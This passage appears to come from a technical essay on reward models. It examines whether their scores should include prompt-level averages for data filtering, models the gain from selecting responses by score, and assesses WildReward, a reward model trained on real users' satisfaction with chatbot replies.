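A random selection would average 2.85, and a selection by the ratings 3.81. At the larger size, correct averages raised the selection's rating by 0.118 points compared with no averages (95 percent interval 0.072 to 0.160), and the rating rose with every seed. The gain over a random selection was therefore about a third larger, although the model ranked responses to the same prompt slightly less well. A developer who chose between these models by within-prompt accuracy, the measure RewardBench uses, would pick the worse one for filtering.

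The control with no averages is the fairer comparison, because shuffled averages train the model on wrong levels and so are easier to beat in principle. At the larger size, though, the two controls did about equally well. Both used training settings tuned for ordinary regression, which may have put them at a small disadvantage.

Correct averages also helped on HelpSteer2, although the between-prompt share of its ratings is near zero. The average of a pair still reflects how good those two responses are, so a model can learn what kind of answer deserves a high score. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way selected responses rated 0.06 points higher than the version without averages and 0.18 points higher than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same pairs. The Bradley–Terry model was nearly as accurate within prompts (66.8 percent against 68.1), so most of its deficit probably came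 from the levels of its scores.

It isn't clear that any of this makes a better language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a training set once by raw scores and once by scores minus the reference average, then trained a policy on each. The two policies did equally well, but neither won more than 51 percent of comparisons with the model they started from, so training had barely changed anything and there was little difference for the judges to detect. The policies also learned through DPO from pairs of responses to the same prompt, so the gap between two responses mattered more than how good both were. Fine-tuning directly on the selected responses would be a better test, because the policy would imitate them.

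### Useful, but too large

The prompt-level part can improve selection even if much of it has nothing to do with quality. Suppose scores and ratings follow normal distributions. The advantage of selecting by score over selecting at random is then proportional to

√s · ρ_b σ_b + √(1 − s) · ρ_w σ_w

where s is the score's between-prompt share, ρ_b and ρ_w are its correlations with the ratings between and within prompts, and σ_b and σ_w are the standard deviations of the ratings between and within prompts. Removing the prompt level completely leaves ρ_w σ_w.

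HelpSteer's ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.48 between prompts and 0.85 within them. A reward model typical of those above would have a share of 0.55, a correlation of 0.5 between prompts and a correlation of 0.45 within them.

| Between-prompt share of the score | Advantage of the top 30% over a random selection |
|---|---|
| 0 (prompt level removed) | 0.45 points |
| 0.28 (the best share for this model) | 0.53 points |
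| 0.55 (as trained) | 0.51 points |
| 0.80 | 0.45 points |

By this estimate, the share is about twice what it should be, but removing the prompt level does more harm than leaving it alone. Shrinking it to the ideal size would gain only 0.02 points, which would explain why Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no clear benefit from partial subtraction or several more elaborate corrections. Most of the losses they measured were larger than the 0.06 points in the table. One likely reason is that an average over a few reference responses has its own errors, which subtraction adds to the scores.

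All of these experiments assume an absolute standard, so they can't show that it is the right one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's correlations on HelpSteer show how much the standard matters. They subtracted each prompt's average across its responses from the scores, the ratings or both. The correlation ranges cover seven reward models.

| What the score should predict | Raw score | Score minus prompt average |
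|---|---|---|
| The rating | 0.39 to 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.40 |
| The rating minus the prompt's average rating | 0.22 to 0.31 | 0.42 to 0.56 |

Raw scores predict an answer's absolute quality better, but subtracting each prompt's average score gives a better prediction of how the answer compares with others to the same prompt. Someone who filters data so that a policy imitates only good answers has reason to use raw scores. However, a filter based on absolute quality will discard many hard prompts, so those who want the best available answers to such prompts may prefer to subtract the average.

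### Learning from satisfied and dissatisfied users

Human ratings are expensive, and raters may be adjusting them for difficulty. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a reward model on users' replies in real chatbot conversations. A language model sorted these replies into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Dropping the neutral level left about 186,000 responses with labels from 1 to 4.

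WildReward is trained by ordinal regression, which treats the labels as ordered without assuming equal steps between them. For each response, the model estimates the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is 1 plus their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 2.7. Like ordinary regression, this method determines the level of the scores as well as the gaps between them, because each label belongs to a single response.

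Peng and colleagues tested whether scores are comparable across prompts using 948 responses that had received either positive or negative feedback in other conversations. They measured how often a response with positive feedback scored higher than one with negative feedback, where the two responses usually answered different prompts. WildReward did clearly better than reward models trained on preference pairs.

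That test favours WildReward, because its labels come from the same source and nearly the same procedure as the training data, while the other models were trained to predict something else. The test also doesn't separate how well a model assesses responses from how well it predicts which prompts leave users unhappy. Suppose half of the prompts ask for code and half for recipes, and users complain about 80 percent of the code answers and 20 percent of the recipe answers. A model that used only the type of prompt, and scored every recipe above every program, would succeed 80 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

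Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment is a more independent check. On HelpSteer, the responses WildReward selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other reward models, and that average fell by 0.17 points when they subtracted the reference average. Training on levels gave WildReward no visible advantage in this experiment. Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to improve a Llama model, with good results, but that training compared the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to the same prompt, so it didn't require scores to be comparable across prompts.

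Users know what they needed, which gives their satisfaction one advantage over an annotator's rating. But satisfaction may mix difficulty with quality in its own way. Someone who expected no help with a proof may be delighted by a partial answer, while someone who asked for a temperature conversion takes a correct answer for granted and says nothing. Whether users notice mistakes also depends on the prompt. They complain immediately if a program crashes, but they may thank the model for a proof that contains a subtle error.

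Such effects can be large, as refusals show. Users often complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels for this reason. The correction raised the share of test cases in which the smaller version of WildReward preferred the proper refusal from 28.5 to 90.4 percent. Some labels don't come from users' reactions, because the instructions allowed the language model that assigned the labels to judge the response's quality itself when a follow-up message was unclear.

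Peng and colleagues didn't test whether difficulty affects satisfaction, but researchers could do so using tasks with checkable answers. They could take conversations with correct answers and compare how often users were satisfied on prompts that models usually get right and on prompts that models usually get wrong. Doing the same for incorrect answers would show whether users are more forgiving of failure on hard prompts or less likely to notice it.
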